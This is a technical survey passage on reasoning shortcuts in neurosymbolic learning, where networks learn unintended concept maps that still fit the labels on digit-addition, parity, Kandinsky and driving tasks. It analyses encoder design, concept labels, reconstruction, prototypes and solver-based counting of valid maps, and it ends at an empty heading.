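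Whether the objects share an encoder does not matter for addition, but it does for parity. The paper concludes that two concept vectors are enough to identify the intended solution in the disentangled case. This holds for a shared encoder, but not for the factorised maps in the definition, because four of those maps fit every parity label.

The 2026 overview uses the term "architectural disentanglement" for processing independent objects separately. Under this definition, an encoder can be disentangled even if it predicts several concepts from one object and confuses them with one another.

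### The experiment with 30 runs

In a 2023 experiment on complete data, Marconato and colleagues compared joint encoders with shared ones, counting only runs with a likelihood of at least 0.95. With a joint encoder, every parity run had a shortcut, as did 82.9% of addition runs with Semantic Loss and a higher share with the other two methods. No run with a shared encoder had a shortcut.

For addition, the joint network took both digits as one image and had 20 outputs, ten per digit. The shared network took one digit at a time and had ten outputs. For parity, the restricted model was a linear layer with one weight and one bias, applied to the true bit, so the parity test shows only whether training finds the right function among the few that remain.

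The 82.9% figure cannot come from 30 runs, because 24 out of 30 is 80% and 25 out of 30 is 83.3%. It would fit 29 out of 35. The discrepancy does not affect the contrast between the encoders, which the theory predicts because a shared encoder has no shortcut to learn on either task.

For parity, however, the result is evidence for sharing an encoder, not for factorisation alone. Because of the symmetry of random starting weights, a joint network finds the intended map in at most one run in 24, and three separate networks would find it in at most one run in four on average. The separate networks would therefore learn shortcuts in about 75% of runs or more, even though they satisfy the paper's definition of disentanglement.

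### Whether joint networks learn factorised maps

A joint encoder can also express factorised maps, so the restriction would be unnecessary if training tended to produce them anyway. The runs with a joint encoder on addition suggest that it usually does not. With complete coverage, the identity is the only factorised map that fits the sums, so every run with a shortcut must have learned a map in which at least one output depends on the other digit, apart from small deviations because the runs were only near-optimal.

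Some of these runs may have only exchanged the two digits, which is a milder fault. Because of the same symmetry in the starting weights, runs should learn the exchanged digits as often as the intended ones on average. Semantic Loss learned the intended digits in about 17% of its runs, so it probably exchanged them in about another 17%. This leaves roughly two-thirds that mixed the digits in some other way. The proportion is higher for the other two methods, which learned the intended digits in one run combined.

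The parity results do not help answer this question. Flipping two bits is both a shortcut and a factorised map, so a 100% shortcut rate could come from either kind of solution.

The driving networks, which collapsed all the true concept vectors for certain actions into one, provide further evidence. Suppose a network outputs "green light" alone whenever the car may move forward. It then outputs "green light" even when the only reason to move is a clear road. But when none of the nine concepts for moving and stopping is present, it must mark the green light as absent, because K allows no other vector for that label. There is no green light in either case, so the output depends on something other than the green light, and the map cannot be factorised.

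Both kinds of evidence come from small networks trained in one study. A larger network, or one trained differently, might be more likely to factorise, but the label objective does not reward factorising.

### When the input does not divide into objects

Separate and shared encoders require an input that divides into parts that each carry one concept. Digit addition meets this requirement trivially because its input is two images side by side.

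For BDD-OIA, the full driving task, Marconato and colleagues used a joint encoder to extract concepts, although their pipeline included an object detector. The pre-trained detector and a further convolutional layer turned each dashcam frame into a single vector of 2,048 numbers. Five fully connected layers then reduced this vector to 21 outputs, one for each concept. The last layer computed every output from the same 128 numbers, so any output could respond to any part of the scene.

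Over ten runs on this task, DeepProbLog's F1 score averaged 71.4 on the actions, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 39.4 on the concepts, with a standard deviation of 6.2. The much larger spread on the concepts is what one would expect if different runs had learned different concept maps that led to much the same actions. Poor perception can also make concept scores unstable, but an extractor trained directly on concept labels had a standard deviation of only 0.1.

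The rules would not be much of an obstacle if the scene could be divided. A left turn requires at least one of three reasons in favour and none of three reasons against. If each of these six concepts had its own network and its own part of the image, and all 64 combinations occurred, the only valid map would be the identity. No network could be constant, because every concept affects the label in some situation, and flipping any set of concepts would change at least one situation from allowing the turn to forbidding it. With a joint encoder for the same six concepts, about 10¹⁰⁶ maps are valid.

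However, real roads cannot provide all 64 combinations. A lane on the left is one reason in favour of a turn, and the absence of one is a reason against. If exactly one of these were true in every scene, a turn would be allowed whenever none of the three reasons against it was present. The labels would then provide no information about the other two reasons in favour, a green light for turning and traffic to follow, so separate networks for those two concepts could output anything.

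Finding the objects is also difficult. According to the 2026 overview, processing objects separately in BDD-OIA would require either true bounding boxes, which are seldom available, or boxes and segmentations predicted by another model, which can introduce noise. If the detector missed the pedestrian who was the reason for the label "stop", no crop would show that pedestrian, and training would push the network to report a reason in some other crop. Some of the 21 concepts do not correspond to a box, such as "road clear", which describes the whole scene, and "no lane on the left", which describes an absence.

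Even after a model divides an image perfectly into objects, it must still learn the concepts within each object. Kand-Logic, another task in the suite by Bortolotti and colleagues, shows two images with three geometric figures each. Every figure has one of three shapes and one of three colours. The label is positive if the two images have the same pattern of colours or the same pattern of shapes, where the pattern is whether all three figures are the same, exactly two are, or all three differ.

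Suppose a single network reads each figure separately. The label depends only on which figures match, so the network can rename the three colours in six ways and the three shapes in six ways. It can also report colours as shapes and shapes as colours, because the rule treats them alike. That gives 6 × 6 × 2 = 72 valid maps, even if the training data contain every possible pair of images. Using separate networks for shape and colour would not remove this swap unless something prevented the colour network from seeing the shape, and cropping the image cannot do that. According to the 2026 overview, architectural disentanglement does not prevent all shortcuts on Kandinsky tasks and has not been tested on BDD-OIA.

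### Encoders that find the objects themselves

Recent work on object-centric learning tries to avoid cutting up the input by hand. It often uses slot attention, in which a fixed number of vectors, called slots, compete for the features of an image until each slot represents one object. In *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning* (2026), the slots share their weights, so any slot can represent any object. This restricts the model as a shared encoder would, without hand-made crops. It also means that the slots have no fixed order. This doesn't matter for a sum, but a rule that distinguishes left from right would have to get each object's position from the slot itself.

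*Neurosymbolic Object-Centric Learning with Distant Supervision* (2025) trains such an encoder from the labels of the reasoning task. One part of the network estimates whether a slot contains an object, and another classifies the object. On CLEVR-Addition, where the training label is the result of an addition over a scene with several objects, concept accuracy was 96.28%. This is far better than the joint encoder's result on BDD-OIA, although the scenes are much simpler. The high accuracy cannot be credited to the division into objects alone, because the system also has a decoder that reconstructs the image, and the paper cites evidence that reconstruction discourages reasoning shortcuts.

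The two 2026 systems add information about the concepts. *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning* combines slot attention with a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct its input. It also adds weak supervision, on the grounds that learning meaningful concepts without any supervision is impossible unless the model has suitable built-in biases. *Weakly supervised concept Bottleneck Learning for Robust Two stage Object centric visual reasoning* (2026) trains the perception stage separately from the reasoning stage and uses concept annotations for as little as 1% of the object instances. With a shared encoder, one annotated object constrains how the network classifies similar objects elsewhere, whereas a joint encoder can fit the annotations for one combination of concepts and still misclassify the same objects in another.

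## What concept labels, further tasks and reconstruction remove from the count

The counting formula counts the candidate maps that give the right label for every concept vector in the training data. Extra information used in training adds conditions that a map must meet, so it can lower the count but never raise it. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues worked out which maps are ruled out by concept labels, further tasks or a requirement to reconstruct the input.

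### Concept labels

Suppose that annotators record the true values of some concepts, indexed by a set I, for every concept vector in a set S. Training then adds a cross-entropy loss that penalises the network when its concepts differ from the annotations. Proposition 5 of the 2023 paper gives the number of deterministic maps that minimise this loss as

Σ 1{αᵢ(g) = gᵢ for every g in S and every i in I}, summed over every map α in A.

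The loss reaches its minimum of zero only if the network puts all its probability on the annotated values. A valid map must meet this condition as well as the original one. For a joint encoder and complete data, with annotations of all concepts for ν_y vectors in each label class, the count becomes

N = Π |C_y|^(|C_y| − ν_y), over every label y.

Annotating a vector reduces its options from |C_y| to one, so each annotation divides the count by the size of the vector's class. On three-bit parity, one annotated vector per class reduces 65,536 valid maps to 4³ × 4³ = 4,096. The count reaches 1 only when all eight vectors are annotated, because even with three vectors in a class annotated, a map can still merge the fourth with one of them. For digit addition, a joint encoder needs annotations for 98 of the 100 pairs, all except (0, 0) and (9, 9). Marconato and Teso point out that the amount of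 annotation needed grows linearly with the number of concept combinations, which grows exponentially with the number of concepts.

Annotating some of the concepts can be enough to leave a single valid map. If every parity vector comes with the values of its first two bits, the label determines the third and the count is 1. For the car, annotating only the red light in all four situations leaves 4 of the 27 valid maps. The network must then read "pedestrian only" correctly, but it can still add or omit a pedestrian whenever the light is red.

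The proposition assumes correct annotations, which real data may not provide. In the full driving task, Marconato and colleagues found many left-turn examples whose annotations marked the necessary reasons for turning as absent. K does not allow a turn without a reason, so no map can satisfy both the annotation and the label of such an example. Left turns were also the only action for which the network still collapsed many concept vectors into one when trained with concept labels.

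### Two labelled digits in MNIST-EvenOdd

When one network reads each digit separately, a label for a 4 applies to every pair that contains a 4. Labelling the 4s fixes the one free value for the even digits and reduces the 36 valid maps to six. Also labelling the 9s fixes the one free value for the odd digits and leaves only the intended map. The table compares this theoretical result with the concept F1 scores from the 2023 experiments, averaged over ten runs.

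| Information used in training | Valid maps left | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums | 36 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Sums, and concept labels for 4 and 9 | 1 | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Sums, concept labels for 4 and 9, and an entropy term | 1 | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |

*Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) repeated the experiment with labels for every image of a 4 or a 9. The labels barely helped two of the three methods. On the same scale, the methods' concept scores were 1, 22 and 12.

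The count applies only to networks that minimise both losses, so these results do not contradict it. In the DeepProbLog run with the best label score, the network misread even the 4s and 9s, for which it had labels. The corresponding Logic Tensor Networks run still used only three digits. Semantic Loss read the 4s and 9s correctly and misread other digits.

One likely reason is that a network cannot leave a shortcut one digit at a time. For example, one valid map reads 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 as 2, 4, 6, 4 and 6. If the network corrects only the 4, its answer for 4 + 6 falls from 10 to 8 and for 4 + 8 from 12 to 10. The label loss rises, which pushes the reading of 4 back towards 6. All five even digits would have to change together to keep the sums right.

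The choice of training settings may also have weakened the effect of the concept labels. Marconato and colleagues selected settings first by label F1 and second by the additional loss. For Logic Tensor Networks, they gave the concept labels a weight of only 0.01, because a higher weight interfered with the main objective. Semantic Loss, whose separate label layer does not depend on correct digits, kept a label score of 99.3.

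The entropy term rewards a network for using all concept values equally often. Only one perfect solution is left, so the term has no others to remove, and its large effect must come from how training proceeds. It favours the two valid maps that use all ten digits, the intended one and one that swaps even and odd digits, and the concept labels for 4 and 9 distinguish between them. Without concept labels, DeepProbLog with the entropy term reached 98.1 on the labels and 0.1 on the concepts, as expected if it had learned the swap.

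### Further tasks

A network can also learn several tasks that share the same concepts but have different rules. With T tasks, a valid map must satisfy

β⁽ᵗ⁾(α(g)) = β⁽ᵗ⁾(g) for every task t and every g in the support.

Proposition 4 shows that training on several tasks is equivalent to training on a single task whose knowledge is the conjunction of all the rules. Two concept vectors stay in the same label class only if every task gives them the same label, so a further task is useful only if it separates vectors that previously shared a label. For example, predicting whether the sum of two digits is odd adds nothing if the model is already trained to predict the sum.

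For example, suppose that one network learns the concepts for both the car and an ambulance that may cross red lights and must stop only for pedestrians. "Red light only" now has its own pair of labels, "stop" for the car and "go" for the ambulance. "Pedestrian only" and "both" still share a pair, so the count falls from 27 to 1 × 1 × 2² = 4. The faulty car's map is no longer valid, because the ambulance would drive on when it saw a pedestrian. The labels still do not determine whether there is also a red light behind the pedestrian.

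For a joint encoder that reads two digits, learning the product as well as the sum reduces the count from 4.7 × 10⁷⁸ to 2⁹⁰, or about 1.2 × 10²⁷. The sum and product determine the two digits but not their order, so each of the 90 ordered pairs of different digits has two possible readings. Adding a rule whose result stays the same when the digits are swapped cannot reduce the count further. Learning the sum and the difference between the left and right digits leaves only one map.

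MNIST-AddMul uses the digit pairs 0 and 1, 0 and 2, and 1 and 3. The sums alone and the products alone each leave shortcuts, but together they leave none. The only shortcut for the sums reads 0, 1, 2 and 3 as 1, 0, 1 and 4. It fails on the products because it gives 1 × 1 = 1 instead of 0 for the pair 0 and 2, and 0 × 4 = 0 instead of 3 for the pair 1 and 3. The shortcuts for the products all read 0 correctly, but they fail on the sums because, once 0 is read correctly, the sums can only be right if 1, 2 and 3 are too.

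The training results matched the theory in this case. When Marconato and colleagues trained on both the sums and the products, the concept F1 score was 99.8 for DeepProbLog and Semantic Loss and 98.3 for Logic Tensor Networks, compared with zero for training on the sums alone. But the task is tiny, and for Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks the sums only had to correct the 2, the one digit that both still misread after training on the products.

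### Reconstruction

A reconstruction penalty requires a second network, the decoder, to rebuild the input from the predicted concepts and some additional variables for style. Proposition 6 gives the number of deterministic maps that minimise the penalty as

Σ 1{α(g) ≠ α(g′) for every two different g and g′ in supp(G)}, summed over every map α in A.

Reconstruction requires different concept vectors to have different outputs, because the decoder could not otherwise determine which vector to rebuild. This requirement does not depend on the rules, and it excludes collapses but not symmetries. With labels, complete data and a joint encoder, the count is then Π |C_y|!, the size of the symmetry group. Adding concept labels for ν_y vectors in each class y reduces it to Π (|C_y| − ν_y)!. The table shows the effect on three-bit parity.

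| Annotated vectors per class | Labels and annotations | Labels, annotations and reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65,536 | 576 |
| 1 | 4,096 | 36 |
| 2 | 256 | 4 |
| 3 | 16 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |

Reconstruction saves one annotation per class, because the last vector has to take the only place left. For digit addition, this reduces the annotated pairs from 98 to 81. Marconato and Teso trained DeepProbLog on parity with a decoder but without annotations, and the network rebuilt its input correctly from the wrong bits.

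When some combinations are missing, the condition applies only to vectors in the support, which are pairs of digits rather than single digits. On MNIST-EvenOdd, four of the 36 valid maps send all 16 training pairs to different outputs. One of them maps every odd digit to itself but both 0 and 8 to 4. The decoder can still tell 0 from 8 by the neighbouring digit, because 0 occurs only with 6, and 8 only with 2 and 4.

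Proposition 6 also relies on an assumption, which Marconato and colleagues call A3, that the encoder and decoder keep concepts and style separate. Otherwise, the network could store each digit's identity in the style variables and output the same concepts for every image. The decoder would still rebuild the input perfectly, so the penalty would exclude nothing.

In the experiments, reconstruction alone left the concept score on MNIST-EvenOdd at 0.1 or below for all three methods, and the label scores of DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks fell. With both reconstruction and labels for 4 and 9, DeepProbLog scored 1.9, Semantic Loss 61.5 and Logic Tensor Networks 0.2, even though only one map is then valid. The best DeepProbLog run still used three digits, which would be impossible with a perfect fit. Either the networks had not minimised the penalty or the style variables carried part of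 the digits' identity, but it is unclear from the scores which.

### Prototypes and separability

Andolfi and Giunchiglia use a few labelled images to define the concepts. Their network turns each image into a vector of numbers, called an embedding. The prototype of a concept is the average embedding of its labelled images. The closer a new image's embedding is to that prototype, the more likely the image is to have the concept.

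Write Hᵢ for the values of concept i that have at least one labelled image. Andolfi and Giunchiglia count the maps that satisfy two conditions for every g in the support:

- α(g)ᵢ = gᵢ whenever gᵢ is in Hᵢ.
- β(α(g)) = β(g).

The printed formula joins its equations with "and", but the first condition needs "whenever". Read literally, the formula would rule out every map once two values of a concept had labels.

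This is the same count as with dense concept labels, but the claim is that one labelled image per value is enough. The claim relies on separability, the assumption that images with the same true concepts all lie closest to the same prototype and images with different concepts lie closest to different ones. Separability alone allows that prototype to belong to the wrong concept. But if a value has a single labelled image, its prototype is the embedding of that image, so the image lies at distance zero from the right prototype. By separability, all other images with the same value then lie closest to it too.

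Separability allows no two concept vectors to share a reading, so it excludes all collapses, just as reconstruction does. On MNIST-EvenOdd it would leave two maps before any digit is labelled, and one labelled digit would decide between them. If some handwritten 7s landed closer to the prototype for 1 than to the one for 7, a label on a different 7 would not correct them.

With prototypes and one labelled image for each of the ten digits, the concept F1 scores on MNIST-EvenOdd were 96 for DeepProbLog, 98 for Semantic Loss and 95 for Logic Tensor Networks. An ordinary network, pretrained on the labelled images and more than 150 altered copies of them, scored 55, 42 and 39 with the same three methods. The labels leave only the intended map in both cases, so the advantage of prototypes comes from training. In an ordinary network, the update for an unlabelled image depends only on the loss from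 the rules, whereas with prototypes it also depends on how close the image is to each labelled concept.

Other results suggest that separability can fail. On Kand-Logic, the method needs at least two labelled shapes and two labelled colours. If two of the three shapes have labels, separability leaves only one place for the third, but the concept score for DeepProbLog fell from 94 to 65 when Andolfi and Giunchiglia left one value unlabelled. On the driving task, with 126 annotated images, prototypes raised the concept score only from 8 to 16.

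*Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, published in September 2026, also uses one labelled image per concept and adds no new count. It replaces the loss that researchers have to derive separately for each set of rules. For each training example, the method takes from a stored list concept vectors that yield the correct label, weights them by how well they match the prototypes, and trains the network towards the weighted average. On MNIST-EvenOdd, it read 96.4% of digits correctly. In the same tests, the earlier prototype method read 85.4% correctly with a standard deviation of 17.2 points, which the paper attributes to runs that still fell into shortcuts.

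The paper's Sudoku experiment shows why some labelled digits are necessary. The label records only whether a 4 × 4 board is valid, and renaming the four digits never changes that, so at least 24 maps from true digits to predicted digits fit any collection of boards. A model that learned one of these renamings at random would read one digit in four correctly on average. Two versions of the method without prototypes read 31.8% and 27.1% of digits correctly, while classifying about 75% of boards correctly. With prototypes, digit accuracy was 98.6%.

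### How many labels resolve the remaining ambiguity

If a learner can choose which concepts to have labelled, a few well-chosen labels may be enough. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* gives bounds for one-to-one mappings from neural outputs to r concept values. A label query names one output and returns its intended value. If there are k shortcuts besides the intended mapping, the learner needs at least

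⌈log_r(k + 1)⌉

queries, where the brackets mean rounding up. Each answer has at most r possible values, so q answers can distinguish at most r^q mappings. This is a bound for the worst case, since a lucky first answer may fit only one mapping.

The upper bound on queries is the number of outputs on which at least two valid mappings disagree, because labelling all of them leaves only one valid mapping. If the mappings are one-to-one, one query fewer is always enough, because the last output must take the remaining value.

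The example with four outputs and the constraints φ(n₀) + φ(n₃) = 3 and φ(n₁) + φ(n₂) = 3 has eight valid mappings and four values. The lower bound is ⌈log₄ 8⌉ = 2, and the upper bound is 4. Learning that φ(n₀) = 0 leaves two mappings, and learning that φ(n₁) = 1 then leaves one. The choice of query matters, because asking about n₃ after n₀ would reveal nothing new.

Takemura and colleagues propose always querying the output that has the largest number of distinct values across the remaining mappings. They prove that this takes at most k queries and never more than the number of disputed outputs. In the example, the method would query n₁ or n₂ after n₀ and finish in two steps. The bound assumes a complete list of the valid mappings, which may be very long.

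The counting argument behind the lower bound also applies when different digits may share a value. MNIST-EvenOdd then has 36 valid maps and ten values, so at least two queries are necessary in the worst case, and one even and one odd digit are enough. The labels for 4 and 9 therefore met this minimum, but most of the networks trained on them still learned the wrong digits.

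## Checking a task with a solver before training

Solving the conditions on a concept map by hand works for sums of digits, but few rules are that regular. If the conditions are written as a logical formula, a satisfiability solver can search for values of the variables that make it true, or prove that none exist. The formula depends only on the rules, the concept combinations in the training data and the type of encoder, so the check needs no network or images.

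### Encoding two-bit parity

Suppose the label records whether two bits differ, all four pairs of bits occur in the data, and the same network reads each bit separately. The concept map α then has only two inputs, 0 and 1, and four Boolean variables aᵢⱼ describe it, where aᵢⱼ is true if α sends i to j.

| Clause | Meaning |
|---|---|
| a₀₀ ∨ a₀₁ | 0 has a reading |
| ¬a₀₀ ∨ ¬a₀₁ | 0 does not have two readings |
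| a₁₀ ∨ a₁₁ | 1 has a reading |
| ¬a₁₀ ∨ ¬a₁₁ | 1 does not have two readings |
| ¬a₀₀ ∨ ¬a₁₀ | 0 and 1 are not both read as 0 |
| ¬a₀₁ ∨ ¬a₁₁ | 0 and 1 are not both read as 1 |
| ¬a₀₀ ∨ ¬a₁₁ | α is not the identity |

The first four clauses make α a function. The next two come from the pair (0, 1), whose label is "different". Each pair in the data adds one clause for every output that would give it the wrong label, and for (0, 1) those outputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1). The pair (1, 0) adds the same two clauses. The pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) only repeat the clauses that stop α from mapping one value to two.

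The last clause makes the formula a test of whether the valid map is unique. To satisfy it, a₀₀ or a₁₁ must be false. If a₀₀ is false, a₀₁ must be true, which makes a₁₁ false and a₁₀ true. Starting with a₁₁ false gives the same values, so the only solution is the map that flips both bits. Adding the clause ¬a₀₁ ∨ ¬a₁₀ rules out the flip and leaves the formula with no solution, so the task has exactly two valid maps. A model counter, a program that counts a formula's solutions, would count both in one run if given only the first six clauses.

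For three bits, the vectors 000 and 001 give the clauses ¬a₀₁ and ¬a₁₀. With the last clause included, the formula then has no solution. According to Marconato and colleagues, He and Li's criterion for learnability is also that a constraint problem derived from the task has a single solution.

Digit addition with a shared encoder needs 100 variables and at most 9,330 clauses to cover all 100 digit pairs, which is very small for a modern solver. A joint encoder needs one variable for every pair of concept vectors, or 10,000 variables for addition and about 4 × 10¹² for the driving task's 21 yes-or-no concepts.

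A joint encoder does not need a solver, because the closed-form product gives its count. The appendix to the benchmark paper by Bortolotti and colleagues contains a version of this product for incomplete data that gives far too large a count, because it includes each label class's factor (the size of the class raised to its own power) once per vector instead of once per class. On three-bit parity with complete data, it would give 2⁶⁴ valid maps, although only 2²⁴ maps exist.

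### The counter in rsbench

The benchmark suite rsbench includes a program, countrss, for cases that have no closed form. It takes the rules as a propositional formula, the concept vectors in the training data, and any restrictions on the encoder. It represents a concept map as a matrix of zeros and ones, with one column for each value of each true concept and one row for each value of each predicted concept. Each column contains a single 1, in the row of the predicted value that the map assigns to that true value. Multiplying the matrix by a true concept vector gives the predicted vector, and the formula requires K to assign the correct label to that vector.

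A second, smaller matrix records which predicted concept depends on which true concept. Further clauses can require each predicted concept to depend on exactly one true concept, with no true concept used twice. These clauses still allow the concepts to change order, so the left output may hold the right-hand digit. Users can also add clauses for concept labels.

The program can count exactly or approximately. Approximate counters of this type add random parity conditions, each of which removes about half of the solutions, until few enough remain to list. They then count the listed solutions and double that number once for each condition added. The estimate lies within a chosen factor of the true count with a chosen probability.

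Bortolotti and colleagues report counts for two tasks, the conjunction ("and") and the parity of three bits.

| Training data | Conjunction | Parity |
|---|---|---|
| All eight vectors | 6 | 24 |
| One vector with the label "true" | 48 | 192 |
| One vector with the label "false" | 336 | 192 |

The paper calls all of these reasoning shortcuts, but its counts include the intended map. There are 3! = 6 ways to assign the true bits to the outputs and four functions for each bit, which gives 6 × 4³ = 384 matrices. With complete data, the 24 matrices that fit parity reorder the bits and flip an even number of them (possibly none), and the 6 that fit the conjunction only reorder the bits. For a single training vector, 48 matrices produce each of the eight possible outputs. One output makes a conjunction true and seven make it false, so 48 matrices remain if the conjunction is true and 336 if it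 is false. Some of these matrices describe the same map, because an output that is always 1 does not depend on the bit assigned to it. The 48 matrices for a true conjunction represent 34 different maps.

The paper concludes that parity is the more ambiguous of the two tasks, but this depends on the encoder. With separate encoders that cannot exchange bits, the conjunction has 1 valid map and parity has 4. With a joint encoder, the conjunction has more valid maps than parity, 7⁷ = 823,543 compared with 65,536.

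If each output must depend on a different true concept, the only valid maps are the identity and the one that swaps "red light" and "pedestrian". This restriction excludes the faulty car's map, whose output for a red light depends on both concepts. Marconato and colleagues note in their 2026 overview that the reduction to model counting assumes disentanglement, since the formula would otherwise be far too large for current solvers. A count of 1 from such a formula doesn't guarantee that a network that reads the whole image will learn the intended concepts.

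Training results on four-bit parity fit the theory. With a separate network for each bit and complete data, eight maps are valid. One flips no bits, six flip two and one flips all four, so on average they map half of the bits correctly. Over five runs, DeepProbLog averaged 99% accuracy on the labels and 51% on the concepts.

### A check with answer set programming

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* uses answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which a program states the conditions a solution must meet and a solver lists the solutions. One rule assigns each neural output exactly one value. An optional rule requires each value to be used exactly once, which makes the mapping one-to-one. Each training constraint is a line that forbids combinations of values, such as any values for n₀ and n₃ that do not add up to 3.

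The algorithm first tests whether the intended mapping satisfies every constraint and reports an error if it does not. It then excludes that mapping and uses the solver to find any others that satisfy the constraints. If there are none, it reports that the task is free of shortcuts. Otherwise, it returns the alternatives.

Takemura and colleagues prove that this procedure is sound and complete. It reports a task as "shortcut-free" only if no other one-to-one mapping fits, and if another one fits, it finds it. The guarantee does not cover mappings that merge values, such as the two shortcuts in MNIST-Half. Leaving out the rule that every value must be used once extends the guarantee to these mappings.

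They ran both versions on eight tasks from rsbench, limiting each search to 10,000 mappings. MNIST-XOR is the two-bit parity task encoded above, and MNIST-Math uses equations between digits. In CLE4EVR, the label depends on whether two objects in a rendered scene have the same properties. SDD-OIA is a synthetic version of the driving task BDD-OIA. The times are averages over ten runs of the version that allows repeated values.

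| Task | Neural outputs | Shortcuts, repeated values allowed | Shortcuts, one-to-one only | Time (ms) | Outputs fixed by greedy repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 | 353 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 5 | 2 | 0 | 291 | 1 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 35 | 1 | 300 | 2 |
| MNIST-Math | 4 | 4 | 0 | 303 | 1 |
| Kandinsky | 8 | at least 10,000 | 3,455 | 471 | 8 |
| CLE4EVR | 8 | at least 10,000 | 5,759 | 471 | repair failed |
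| BDD-OIA | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | 528 | 21 |
| SDD-OIA | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | 528 | repair failed |

The running times are a poor guide to how the method scales. MNIST-XOR has only four candidate mappings but took longer than any other digit task, so most of the time is probably fixed overhead. In the last four rows, the solver stopped at its limit, so those times are for finding 10,000 mappings, not counting all of them.

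The counts in those rows also come from only a few hand-made examples. The count for the full dataset can't be higher than the count for these examples, but it could be smaller, even where the table reports "at least 10,000". For Kandinsky, Takemura and colleagues also reduced the number of concepts from 18 to 8. These results show that the hand-made examples do not determine the concepts, but they do not show whether the full datasets do.

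### Repairing an ambiguous task

When the check finds shortcuts, a greedy algorithm adds constraints until none remain. It picks one shortcut, finds an output where it differs from the intended mapping, fixes that output to its intended value, and then reruns the check. Every round removes at least the chosen shortcut and never removes the intended mapping, so a task with k shortcuts needs at most k rounds. Fixing an output is equivalent to labelling one kind of image, such as all the 4s.

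On MNIST-EvenOdd, the algorithm fixed two outputs, which matches the one even and one odd digit that the equations require. On Kandinsky and BDD-OIA, it fixed every output, so the rules and examples did not reduce the labelling needed.

The two failures conflict with the algorithm as published. A shortcut that remains after several rounds agrees with the intended mapping on every output already fixed, so each round must fix a new output. No outputs would be left to vary after at most eight rounds on CLE4EVR or 21 on SDD-OIA, and the experiments allowed 100. The paper attributes the failure on SDD-OIA to weak constraints and the difficulty of finding a minimal repair, but neither could prevent the algorithm from finishing. The program used in the experiments probably differs from the published description.

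### How hard the problems are

Takemura and colleagues prove that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in less than exponential time. A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Here, that proof is a second valid mapping.

To show that the problem is as hard as any in this class, they translate an arbitrary logical formula into a learning task. Each variable of the formula gets two neural outputs and two values, "true" and "false". The outputs can take the two values in either order, so each one-to-one mapping corresponds to an assignment of truth values. The intended mapping makes every variable true, and a further constraint requires any other mapping to satisfy the formula. A shortcut exists exactly when the formula has a solution, so ruling out shortcuts is at least as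 hard as proving that a formula has no solution, which is a standard coNP-complete problem.

The translation would miss a solution in which every variable is true, because that solution coincides with the intended mapping. The proof therefore adds a new variable that must be false. For the formula x₁ ∨ x₂, the task has three variables (including the new one), six outputs and eight mappings that respect the pairs. The formula has three solutions, so the task has three shortcuts.

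Since solutions and shortcuts match one to one, counting shortcuts is as hard as counting the solutions of a formula. That problem is #P-complete, and experts consider it much harder than finding a single solution.

Finding the smallest repair is NP-hard. The proof uses a task without constraints and a list of possible repairs, each of which fixes a group of outputs. The chosen repairs succeed only if together they fix every output. Choosing the fewest repairs that do this is the set cover problem, which is known to be NP-hard. The proof relies on repairs that fix several outputs at once, so it does not show that finding the fewest individual outputs to fix is also NP-hard.

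These results describe the worst case. The first proof relies on a rule that applies only to mappings other than the intended one, and real knowledge is unlikely to contain anything similar. For sums of two digits with a shared encoder, uniqueness is easy to decide because each connected component of the constraint graph has at most one free number, and a program can check that number's range in a single pass through the data.

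### When the support is unknown

All of these programs need the set of true concept combinations in the training data. The designer of a synthetic dataset knows this set, but someone with only images and labels usually does not.

Partial information about which combinations occur still bounds the number of valid maps for a fixed type of encoder, because covering another combination never raises the count. Assuming that every combination occurs gives a lower bound, and using only the combinations known to occur, perhaps from a small annotated sample, gives an upper bound. The bounds can be far apart. On MNIST-EvenOdd with a shared encoder, the true count is 36 and the lower bound is 1. If only the pairs of even digits are known to occur, the upper bound is 600,000, because each of the five odd digits could have any of ten readings.

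The check also assumes that the input determines the concepts and the concepts determine the label. Bortolotti and colleagues say that countrss works for every task in the suite except BDD-OIA. The answer set program would reject the intended mapping if its constraints included BDD-OIA's contradictory left-turn annotations. Takemura and colleagues avoided this problem by using eight invented scenes that follow the rules.

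## Mixtures of concept maps and the assumption that concepts are independent

The programs in the previous section search for deterministic maps, but a trained network outputs probabilities that it can divide among several concept vectors. Suppose the car's network is given an image with only a pedestrian and assigns probability 0.7 to "pedestrian only" and 0.3 to "red light only". Both vectors lead to "stop", so the network fits the label perfectly, but no list of deterministic maps contains this solution. If such solutions could exist even when the intended map is the only valid deterministic one, a count of 1 would not guarantee that the network learns the intended concepts.

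### Why one valid map leaves one solution

In 2023, Marconato and colleagues showed that they cannot, at least for methods based on probabilistic logic such as DeepProbLog and Semantic Loss. They first proved that any mixture of optimal solutions is also optimal (Proposition 3). These methods add up the probability inside the correct label class. If two extractors each put all their probability there, a weighted average of them does too, because λ × 1 + (1 − λ) × 1 = 1. On that image, the network above is a mixture of the intended map, with weight 0.7, and the faulty car's map, with weight 0.3.

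The converse requires that the input determines the concepts and the concepts determine the label. A network that fits perfectly gives positive probability only to concept vectors with the correct label. Picking one of these vectors for each true concept vector g gives a valid map. If we pick at random using the network's probabilities, the average of the resulting maps is the network's concept map. Every optimal solution is therefore a mixture of valid maps.

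If an optimal network gives positive probability to more than one reading of even one covered combination, we can pick different readings and get at least two valid maps. So if the identity is the only valid map, every optimal network must read every covered combination correctly with probability 1. The argument also works for a network that reads each digit separately and treats its readings as independent, as long as we pick one reading per digit value.

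### Uncertain labels and fuzzy logic

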